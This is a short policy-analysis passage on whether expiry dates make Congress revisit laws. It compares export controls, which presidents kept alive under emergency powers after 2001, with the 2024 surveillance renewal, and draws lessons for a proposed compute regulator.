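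Expiry dates are supposed to make Congress reconsider a law, but they worked poorly for export controls. When the previous export control act lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. An expiry date has worked better for foreign surveillance, where Congress added limits on searches of Americans' messages when it renewed the law in 2024. The difference may be that the intelligence agencies feared losing their powers, whereas BIS could carry on without a new law. An expiry date for a compute regulator would therefore need a ban on using emergency powers as a substitute. Even then, each renewal would give the industry another chance to weaken the law.
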